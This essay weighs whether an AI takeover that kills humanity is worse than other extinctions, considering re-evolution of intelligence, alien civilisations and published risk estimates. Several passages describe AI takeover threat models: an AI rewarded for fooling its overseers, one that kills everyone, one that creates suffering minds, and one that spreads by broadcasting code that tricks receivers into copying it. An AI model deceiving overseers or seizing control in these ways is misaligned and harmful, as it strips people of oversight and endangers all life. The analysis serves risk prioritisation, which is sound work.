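- Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a brain handles information. On global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a system makes it available to many of its specialised parts at once, and a computer could do that too.

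Other researchers doubt that a computer could be conscious, no matter how well it processed information. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, particularly on how a body regulates itself to stay alive. Octopuses can't help us decide between Seth's view and Barnett's, because they are both alive and able to process information. If Seth is right, a universe full of machines might contain no experience, which Bostrom has compared to a Disneyland without children. Someone who considered the two views equally likely, and thought that only experience matters, would have to halve any estimate of *a*.

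The AI in charge might also create conscious beings without being conscious itself, or be conscious without creating others that are. Barnett doubts that humans would do better. Some people would want to fill the universe with happy lives, but he argues that few are total utilitarians, and that when people create conscious beings other than their children, they mostly do so to use them, as in farming. He expects even an aligned AI to spend most of its resources on what people want to consume. Whether the machines producing those goods were conscious would then depend on what was cheapest, as it would under an unaligned AI.

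Barnett's argument shows that a human future might contain less deliberate good than optimists hope, but not that an AI's future would contain as much. If even one person in a thousand used a share of the galaxy to create good lives, they could create an enormous number, while an AI that didn't care about such things would create none on purpose. Barnett accepts that alignment is clearly valuable for people alive now, and he thinks extinction by AI would be bad mainly because it would kill them.

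The writer Daniel Faggella calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it decide the future. He requires it to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. An AI could take over the world without meeting either requirement.

### Is an AI closer to us than another species would be?

An AI that learned from human writing would know our history, jokes and moral arguments, whereas a later species would know nothing about us unless it found a message. A large training set contains about 100 trillion word fragments, which would take a person about 3 million years to read at one a second. Barnett expects an AI's preferences to resemble those in its training data, at least roughly, because it would build them from human concepts.

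A later intelligent species would probably share some of our evolved feelings, such as fear and parental love. An AI can describe these feelings without having them.

In a forum debate on AI successors, one contributor said he would value a universe run by aliens at 50 to 90% of one under human control, but one run by an AI that had taken over at only 10 to 30%. He would also be fairly happy to hand the universe to dogs if people had carefully made them as intelligent as humans. His opponent found it bizarre to prefer aliens to AIs, since AIs learn from us and aliens do not, and added that evolution rewards deception and ruthlessness too.

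The first contributor's best reply was that he was judging only AIs that succeed in taking over. People will try to train AI to behave well, so a takeover is evidence that the training went wrong, and perhaps that it rewarded the AI for fooling its overseers. Counting only these AIs can change the estimate a lot. Suppose half of all advanced AIs are decent, with a future worth 60% of ours, and half are ruthless, with a future worth 5%. The average across all of them is about 33%. But if the decent ones take over 2% of the time and the ruthless ones 20%, ten out of eleven takeovers are by ruthless AIs, and the average future after a takeover is worth only 10% of ours.

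His opponent did not think a takeover was strong evidence of this. But the takeover that matters here also kills every human, and an AI that cared about us even slightly would probably keep some people alive. A later species would not face this filter, because it could come to exist without killing anyone.

| Who | Which AI | Worth of its future |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | An unaligned AI | 25%, but possibly 0% or over 90% |
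| Christiano, 2019 | A random AI | About 50% |
| Forum contributor | One that has taken over | 10 to 30% |
| His opponent | An unaligned AI built tomorrow | 15% |

The opponent gave a surprisingly low figure for someone defending AI because he also cared about people alive today and their communities. He valued even an aligned AI that came 100 years later at only 50%.

Since the selection effect seems real, the contributor's range is the most relevant to takeover. An AI that killed everyone probably belongs near the bottom of that range, which puts *a* close to the 14% that the pandemic leaves. The forum contributor who gave re-evolution a 99.95% chance should be still less sure whether the takeover or the pandemic is worse. He agreed that a rogue AI would not let another species take control, but he would not assume that the AI's future was worthless. He thought extinction caused by AI would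 be bad in the next few years, because nobody would have had time to plan a good transition, but not obviously bad if sentient and benevolent AIs took our place.

### When would the AI's future be worse than nothing?

All these estimates treat an empty universe as the worst case. An AI might create something worse, suffering on a vast scale, without wanting to. Pain steers animals away from damage, and an AI might find it equally useful in the worker minds it builds. It would have no reason to avoid this if it did not care how they felt. Humans might build such minds too, but some people would object.

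Christiano thought deliberate harm was a more plausible route to disaster. If several powerful groups competed, one might threaten to create something another hated, and then carry out the threat. He put the chance of large-scale harm from this at around 1% and guessed that competition between groups might double it. The danger can therefore arise without an AI takeover, and a single AI that had already defeated everyone would have nobody left on Earth to threaten.

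How much a small chance of the worst future matters depends on how bad that future is compared with how good the best one is. Christiano asked how likely the best future would have to be for someone to accept a gamble between it and the worst. Most of his own answers lay between 50% and 99%. An answer of 50% implies that the worst future is as bad as the best is good, so a 1% chance of it hardly matters. An answer of 99% implies that it is 99 times as bad, so a 1% chance of it cancels the value of an entire good future.

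If *a* is negative, takeover is worse than the pandemic even if intelligence could never evolve again. The ranking would then be right, but re-evolution would not be the main reason for it.

### Would aliens use the space we left?

Intelligent life might also come from other planets. The contributor who first gave re-evolution an 80% chance thought that in half of the remaining cases, aliens might use the resources humans left behind. That would leave a 10% chance that nobody used them.

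*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known model of how aliens would spread. It starts with the puzzle of why we appeared so early. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows with the *n*th power of the time available, so if there are six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. Over 99% of civilisations should therefore appear later than ours, unless planets around these stars are unsuitable or there are very few hard steps.

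"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that some civilisations become "grabby": they expand in every direction at the same high speed, visibly change the space they control and give it up only to one another. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can appear in empty space, as ours did. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore live before then.

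The model has only three unknowns:

- **How quickly the chance of a new civilisation rises with time.** This depends on the number of hard steps. Hanson and colleagues use a power of six, with 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
- **How often grabby civilisations appear.** They treat today's date as a typical time for one to begin, whether or not our descendants become one.
- **How fast they expand.** Slow expanders would look huge in our sky, and we see none, so they must travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

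The last inference works because a civilisation that expands quickly gives little warning. If one started a billion light years away and expanded at 90% of the speed of light, its first light would reach us about 110 million years before its ships. At half the speed of light, the gap would be a billion years.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants might meet such a civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. Based on their figure for the density of galaxies, about 38 billion galaxies lie within 16.5 billion light years of us, the farthest Ord calculated we could reach. So in this model, even a thriving human civilisation would get less than 0.1% of the galaxies it could reach if nobody else existed.

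If humans died out, other civilizations would eventually take most of the resources we would have used, according to *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*. The 84% estimate depends on an unusual idea in decision theory, that we should count the choices of our exact copies elsewhere as our own. This gives extra weight to universes with many civilizations, because they would contain more copies of us. Without that idea, the proportion could be much lower.

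There are other reasons for doubt. The puzzle about our early arrival disappears if long-lived stars are bad places for life, and it weakens if Mills and colleagues are right that evolution needed few hard steps or none. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expansion is easy to see. The empty sky suggests that civilisations using the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but it does not rule out machines that spread quietly. If such machines exist, we can't infer their speed from not seeing them, and some could be much closer than the model implies. Sandberg and colleagues, however, put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%.

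Suppose there is a 50% chance that other civilisations exist within reach, that they would take 84% of our share, and that their future, like a later species', is worth 55% of ours. They would make up for some of the loss whenever no later species on Earth succeeded, which happens 75% of the time on the earlier assumptions. On these figures, aliens would make up for about 17% of the loss after the pandemic, compared with 14% for re-evolution, for a total of about 31%.

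The 55% may be too high, since the expanders could be AIs that replaced their own makers. A reader of the same series of posts objected that people can influence a human future but not the behaviour of aliens. That is a reason to prevent human extinction, but it does not make an alien civilisation less valuable if we do go extinct.

### What would an AI from Earth do to them?

An expanding AI would claim the space first and defend it. The extra 17 points would then be lost, and the AI's future would have to be worth more than 31% of ours, rather than 14%, for takeover to be the better outcome. Few of the estimates for an AI that has taken over are that high. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* similarly concludes that if others would use our share about as well as we would, preventing extinction matters less and aligning any AI that spreads from Earth matters more.

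A human civilisation would take the same space from its neighbours, so the objection to the AI is that it might do nothing worthwhile with that space. An AI that stayed near the Sun would leave nearly all of the space to those neighbours.

An expanding AI could do much more harm if it reached inhabited planets. Because of this danger, Harling treated AI as a wider threat than climate change. One reader of Christiano's 2018 post concluded that if valuable alien life is likely within our reach, a worthless AI that expands is much worse than destroying ourselves with nuclear weapons.

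*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes using radio telescopes to send aliens a warning now. An AI might spread fastest by broadcasting a signal that tricks whoever receives it into building a copy of the AI, so the message would advise aliens never to run code from Earth. If the warning worked, the AI would have to send ships. A ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, about 280,000 years after the message, which would give anyone there time to prepare.

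Readers pointed out that humans have had radio for little more than a century, so very few civilisations would be able to understand the message but not have already thought of the danger. The message might also give them the idea of building an AI. Nobody in the discussion had calculated how large a receiver they would need.

The model of grabby aliens suggests that there would be few civilisations to warn. Grabby neighbours, which expand, could presumably defend their territory. Quiet civilisations, which never expand, would be rare. Fewer than about 1 in 10,000 civilisations could become grabby for even one other quiet civilisation to have existed at any time in our galaxy. This estimate assumes that quiet civilisations last a million years on average, so most would have died out long before an AI arrived.

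Planets with animals but no civilisation could be far more common than planets with one, especially if the last step to intelligence is hard. An AI that used those planets for raw materials would end any chance of intelligent life evolving from their animals, as it would on Earth.

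## How much does this change the ranking of AI against other risks?

Comparing an AI takeover with another route to extinction takes two things: the probability of each catastrophe, and the share of the future that each would destroy. Let *c* be the probability of the catastrophe itself. The other letters keep their meanings: *p* is the chance that another advanced civilisation evolves, *q* the chance that it survives its own dangers, *r* the relative value of its future, and *a* the relative value of the AI's. The expected losses are:

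- for an extinction without AI, *c* × (1 − *pqr*)
- for an AI takeover, *c* × (1 − *a*)

If takeover and a pandemic are equally probable, the expected loss from takeover is (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *pqr*) times the expected loss from the pandemic. This ratio is AI's weight. With a weight of 2, one percentage point of takeover risk matters as much as two points of pandemic risk. Takeover is the smaller loss if the weight is below 1.

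| *p* | *q* | *r* | *pqr* | Weight if *a* = 0 | Weight if *a* = 25% | Weight if *a* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 14% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A weight of 10 requires near certainty about evolution, a later species' survival and its values. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 97%. Even a weight of 2 requires about 79% for each. With the middling values from earlier sections, shown in the last row, the argument adds only about 16% to the importance of AI takeover, assuming the AI's own future is worth nothing. Allowing a 10% chance that the AI would let another civilisation arise lowers that to about 14%.

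*Not all x-risk is the same*, the forum post that sorts risks by how far they reach, got a much higher figure. It assumes that the universe will be usable for another 100 billion years, that a later species would take half a billion years to appear, and that each year under its control would be worth 70% of a year under ours. Human extinction then loses about 30 billion of a possible 100 billion units of value, while an AI that sterilises everything within reach loses all 100 billion, so AI gets a weight of about 3.3. But the calculation treats the later species as certain to evolve and survive. If both chances are 50%, the weight falls to about 1.2.

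One reader of that post took the opposite view, that an AI catastrophe would be less bad than the end of all life on Earth from some other cause, because the AI would carry on some of our thoughts and values. This amounts to giving *a* a high value in the formula.

Another estimate of *p* comes from Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022), where 93 forecasters gave a 40% chance that this would happen while Earth was still habitable. With the same middling values for *q* and *r*, that makes AI's weight about 1.1. But the question covers human extinction from any cause, so the 40% may already account for extinctions caused by an AI that would prevent a successor. If half of the extinctions the forecasters had in mind were of that kind, 40% overall would imply an 80% chance of a successor after the other extinctions, and AI's weight would be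 nearly 1.3. The forecasters also have little incentive to be accurate, because the question isn't due to resolve until 3001.

### What if our own future is not secure?

So far we have assumed that humanity is certain to reach a long and secure future if it avoids the catastrophe in question. If our chance of getting there is instead *h*, AI's weight becomes (*h* − *a*) ÷ (*h* − *pqr*). When *h* is 50% and the AI's future is worthless, the middling values give a weight of about 1.4 instead of 1.2. Takeover is still the worse outcome only if *a* is smaller than *pqr*.

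If *h* fell below *pqr*, the formula would imply that replacing humans was an improvement. Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, stated a version of this test that leaves out the relative value of the two futures. Human extinction would be better for life on Earth only if the chance that intelligence evolved again, multiplied by the chance that the new species avoided extinction, was greater than our own chance of avoiding it:

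*p* × *q* > *h*

Tonn concluded that humans are "earth-life's best bet". The inequality is hard to satisfy because we already exist, while the later species would still have to evolve. If that species were exactly as likely to survive as we are, *pq* could not exceed *h*. If *p* is 50%, it would have to be more than twice as likely to survive as we are. If its future were also worth only 55% of ours, it would have to be more than 3.6 times as likely to survive.

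Someone who thinks AI leaves us only a 10% chance has little reason to give a later species even odds, since that species would presumably learn to build AI too. If *p* and *q* are both 50%, *pq* is 25% and the test favours a successor, but if *q* is also 10%, *pq* falls to 5%, below our own 10%. The inequality also counts only the long-run future, not the deaths of more than eight billion people.

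### Do a successor's values cancel out?

Harling's comparison of a pathogen with an asteroid fits the same formula. Allowing for a later species as good as ours lowered the pathogen's importance relative to the asteroid from 100 to about 74 (100 × 0.70 ÷ 0.95).

He thought a later species' values would not affect such comparisons, because its chance of sharing our morality (say, 10%) would be the same after every kind of extinction.

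This is wrong because the losses are proportional to 1 − *pqr*, not to *pqr*, so *r* doesn't cancel. With *r* at 10%, the losses after the pathogen and the asteroid are 97% and 99.5% of the future, and the ratio is about 97 instead of 74, which removes nearly all of Harling's correction.

For the same reason, it matters little which non-AI catastrophe we compare with AI. If the chance of re-evolution is 60% after one disaster and 50% after another, then with the middling values of *q* and *r*, the expected losses are 83.5% and 86% of the future. Harling wanted to rank nuclear war and climate change higher relative to pandemics, but a gap this small would hardly change their ranking.

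### Applying it to Ord's figures

In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. By these estimates, AI was already about three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics, before accounting for the possibility that another intelligent species could evolve after human extinction.

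| Assumptions | Importance of AI relative to engineered pandemics |
|---|---|
| Both destroy everything | 3 |
| *p* = 50%, *q* = 50%, *r* = 55%, *a* = 0 | 3.5 |
| *p* = 50%, *q* and *r* = 100%, *a* = 0 | 6 |
| *p* = 90%, *q* and *r* = 100%, *a* = 0 | 30 |
| *p* = 50%, *q* = 50%, *r* = 55%, *a* = 50% | 1.7 |

AI ranks first in every row. With the middle values, it would fall below engineered pandemics only if the AI's future were worth more than about 71% of ours.

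The probabilities themselves are much less certain than this. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the true ratio of AI risk to engineered pandemic risk could be from one third to 27. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* found even a factor of three surprisingly precise for this subject. It also pointed out that his AI figure might cover several different scenarios, including an AI that seizes power, one that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to help, and one that faithfully serves a tyrant. The argument about re-evolution is about the AI that seizes power.

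Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics has similar problems. It covers existential catastrophes, so it could include a collapse that people survive but never recover from. *Exaggerating the risks*, a critical series on such estimates, argues that Ord does not give enough support for the figure, and notes that some other researchers' estimates of biological risk are far lower than those of leading effective altruists. If the true figure were 1 in 3,000, AI would be 300 times as important as engineered pandemics, or about 350 times after accounting for the possibility of a later intelligent species.

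Another of Harling's readers tried to adjust Ord's 16% total directly. He assumed that a species capable of moral thought appears about every 500 million years and then faces the same risk as we do. He also assumed that most of the value of the future lies more than 0.8 to 1.2 billion years away, so a long delay would lose little of it. His model lowered the total to between 9.8% and 12%. He spent a couple of minutes on it and advised against taking the figures seriously.

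The model also assumes that a successor could evolve after any catastrophe, including an AI takeover. AI takeover accounts for about 10 of the 16 points. If we apply his discount of 25 to 39% only to the other 6 points, the total falls to about 14%, and AI's share rises from 62% to around 70%.

### Applying it to newer estimates

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whose 2021 study found that very slow rates of evolution fit our history, now runs a large biosecurity funding programme. In August 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival at 1 to 3%. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe in the next hundred years at between 0.01% and 1%.

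Estimates for AI are usually higher. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit, surveyed in February 2026, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. According to the write-up, people who already think the risk is high are more likely to attend such a summit, so the figure shows what people in this field believe but is a poor guide to expert opinion in general.

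If 20 of those 25 percentage points come from AI takeover and the biological risk is 2%, AI is 10 times as important as the biological risk, or about 11.6 times after allowing for the chance that another intelligent species evolves later. This adjustment doesn't change which risk ranks higher.

But most takeovers might not kill everyone. In the discussion under the survey, one reader quoted Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who guessed that about 25% of takeovers would lead to literal human extinction within 300 years. On that guess, only 5 of the 20 points are extinction. In the other 15, people survive, so intelligent life doesn't need to evolve again, and the loss depends on what the AI leaves them. If the future were worth 30% of ours in those cases and 10% when everyone died, the average would be 25%. AI's weight would then be about 0.9, and the 10 to 1 ratio would fall slightly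 instead of rising.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. If progress is slow, the estimate for AI is 2%. These figures can't be used in the formula, because a disaster that kills 10% of people leaves billions alive, so no later species is needed to replace us. But they show how much the ranking depends on the speed of AI progress. The median expert attributes about 67% of catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. That difference changes the odds that a catastrophe would come from AI by a factor of nearly 5, compared with a factor of 1.2 from the possibility of a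 later species.

Sorting catastrophes by cause can also mislead. Snyder-Beattie worries that AI models will help people make biological weapons, and a survey might count the resulting pandemic as an AI catastrophe. But if it killed everyone and left no AI in control, the loss would be 1 − *pqr*, the same as after any other pandemic that killed everyone. The argument depends on what is left on Earth, whatever the cause, and estimates of "AI risk" often don't separate extinctions that leave an AI in control from those that don't.

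### Does a 90% chance of replacement make extinction unimportant?

MacAskill argues against relying on intelligent life evolving again, because even a 90% chance of another civilisation leaves a 10% chance that nothing ever replaces us. If the future could be enormous, a 10% chance of losing all of it is still among the worst things that could happen.

That is a good answer to someone who says human extinction would not matter much, but it does not defend the usual ranking of risks. If a 90% chance of another civilisation meant recovering 90% of the value, a pandemic would be a tenth as bad as a takeover that left nothing, and comparing the two by probability alone would overstate the pandemic's relative importance tenfold. The better defence is that *q* and *r* are well below 1, so even a *p* of 90% recovers much less than 90% of the value.

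The forum contributor who put the chance of failure after an asteroid at 0.05% has a different reason to think the discount hardly matters. He believes extinction without AI is so improbable that there is almost no risk to discount. In a comment on *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk in which Ord updated his book, he compared his estimates with Ord's. He took Ord's figure for nuclear war to imply an annual risk of about 5 in a million, which is 843,000 times his own estimate. For volcanoes, Ord's estimate was nearly 15 million times his.

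Another reader asked how anyone could be so sure. Giving even 1% weight to Ord's figure makes the yearly risk at least 5 in 100 million, more than 8,000 times the contributor's estimate. The contributor answered that the weight we give a model should depend on whether its predictions are believable. He said that crude reasoning from how long our species has existed could also imply a one-in-a-million chance of someone growing taller than the distance from Earth to the Sun.

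A third participant's argument seems better. We can rule out such a giant for many separate reasons: muscles could not hold up the body, there would not be enough food, and nobody can breathe outside the atmosphere. Without these physical limits, a curve fitted to human heights would be much less convincing. The contributor's estimate for war depends largely on fitting a curve to deaths in past conflicts and extending it far beyond anything that has happened.

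Still, he may be right that nuclear extinction is very unlikely. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord wrote that there was no known scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals could cause human extinction, though he expected the arsenals to grow and thought nuclear risk had risen since his book.

If AI already makes up nearly all of the risk, the discount cannot change its rank. One forum commenter guessed that more than 90% of the ways humans might go extinct involve AI agents or something else that would hold back a new species. If AI's share is 90%, the middling values raise it only to about 91%, and it would rise to about 95% if a later species recovered half the value after every other disaster.

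Picking out the largest risk also introduces a bias. If people estimate many threats with large errors, the threat that ranks highest is likely to be one they have overestimated. A forum post from June 2026 simulated this and found that the estimated probability of the top threat could be too high by a median factor of more than 50,000, although its author said the figure might be wrong by orders of magnitude. An error that large requires very unreliable estimates, but opinions about AI do vary that much. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the 5th and 95th percentiles of forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100 were about 1 in a million and 37%.

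### If intelligence evolves easily, is AI easier to build?

One of Harling's readers noticed that evidence for re-evolution might make the risk from AI more important in two ways. If intelligence evolves readily, other catastrophes are less final, so AI matters more by comparison. The same evidence suggests that intelligence is not very hard to produce, so people may build advanced AI sooner and have less time to make it safe.

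The second effect comes from an old argument that AI is feasible. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of how it works, so engineers with some understanding should be able to produce it too. Forecasters have also put an upper limit on the computing power required by estimating how much it would take to simulate evolution until it produced intelligence like ours.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explained in *How hard is artificial intelligence?* that this overlooks the observation selection effect. If intelligence evolves on most planets like ours, simulating one planet's history might be enough. If it evolves on only one in 20,000, engineers who copied evolution blindly would have to simulate about 20,000 planets on average, and the upper limit on the computing needed would be 20,000 times as high. Evidence that intelligence evolves easily, such as the abilities of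 crows and octopuses, therefore also lowers the estimate of how much computing AI might need.

Harling replied that this would not affect our actions, because we could not influence AI built by a later species after our extinction. But the reader was talking about the AI that humans are building now. Harling's reply does suggest that if AI is easy to build, a later species will face the danger too, probably early in its industrial history. The evidence that raises *p* would then also lower *q*, so the chance that a successor reaches a secure future might not rise much.

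The link matters less than it did in 2012, because people can now judge how soon advanced AI might arrive by looking at existing AI systems and no longer have to rely on evidence from animals such as crows. The survey respondents' median date for AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. Respondents who expected it sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

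The success of language models is weak evidence that intelligence would evolve again, because they learn from text that humans wrote. That text gives them language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, the two things that other animals have not evolved and that may have been the hard step. Their success therefore doesn't show that the descendants of crows, for example, would develop either one without humans to learn from.

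### Severity, probability and what anyone can do

To decide where to spend money, people need to know how much it would reduce each risk, as well as how the risks rank by expected loss. Elga et al. (2025) set up a simple version of this problem, in which people divide $100 million between several possible disasters to maximise the chance of surviving all of them. The best division depends on the chance of surviving each disaster without any spending and on how far the budget could raise that chance, so a large risk that money cannot reduce should get nothing.

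Snyder-Beattie used this kind of reasoning to explain why he works on pandemics. Even if AI had a 30% chance of causing extinction and biology only 1 to 3%, he thought biology could be the better field to work in because so much remains to be done. He counted fewer than 100 people working full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. His team's plan relies on respirators, protected buildings, early detection and medical countermeasures, and they think it could at least halve the risk.

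Suppose the plan cut the biological risk from 2% to 1%. If a later species could never replace us, the same money spent on AI would have to lower the risk of takeover by a full percentage point to do as much good, for example from 20% to 19%. With the middling values and a worthless AI future, a cut of 0.86 points, to 19.14%, would be enough. Nobody can predict the effect of AI safety spending to within the difference of 0.14 points, so the argument would shift money towards AI, as Harling suggested, only where two projects were almost tied.

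Some people who think AI is very dangerous do not want to spend more on preventing a misaligned AI takeover. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), respondents to the February 2026 survey averaged −0.14 for resources devoted to this problem. Almost all of the lean towards less came from those who expected advanced AI after 2032. Support was much stronger for preventing people from using AI to seize power, which averaged +0.78, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more. A permanent regime established this way could also keep new species from evolving or leaving Earth, so the argument about re-evolution gives no clear reason to favour either problem over the other.

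The chance of re-evolution gives a modest reason to favour some work on biological risks. Mirror bacteria might kill many of the animals from which a later intelligent species would have to evolve. If they cut the chance of re-evolution from 50% to 10%, extinction by mirror bacteria would destroy about 97% of the expected value, compared with 86% for a virus that infects only humans. Preventing one percentage point of extinction risk from mirror bacteria would then be worth about 13% more than preventing one point from such a virus. Snyder-Beattie put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1 to 2%, then lowered the estimate to perhaps 0.25% after most of the scientists who had wanted to make them agreed not to.
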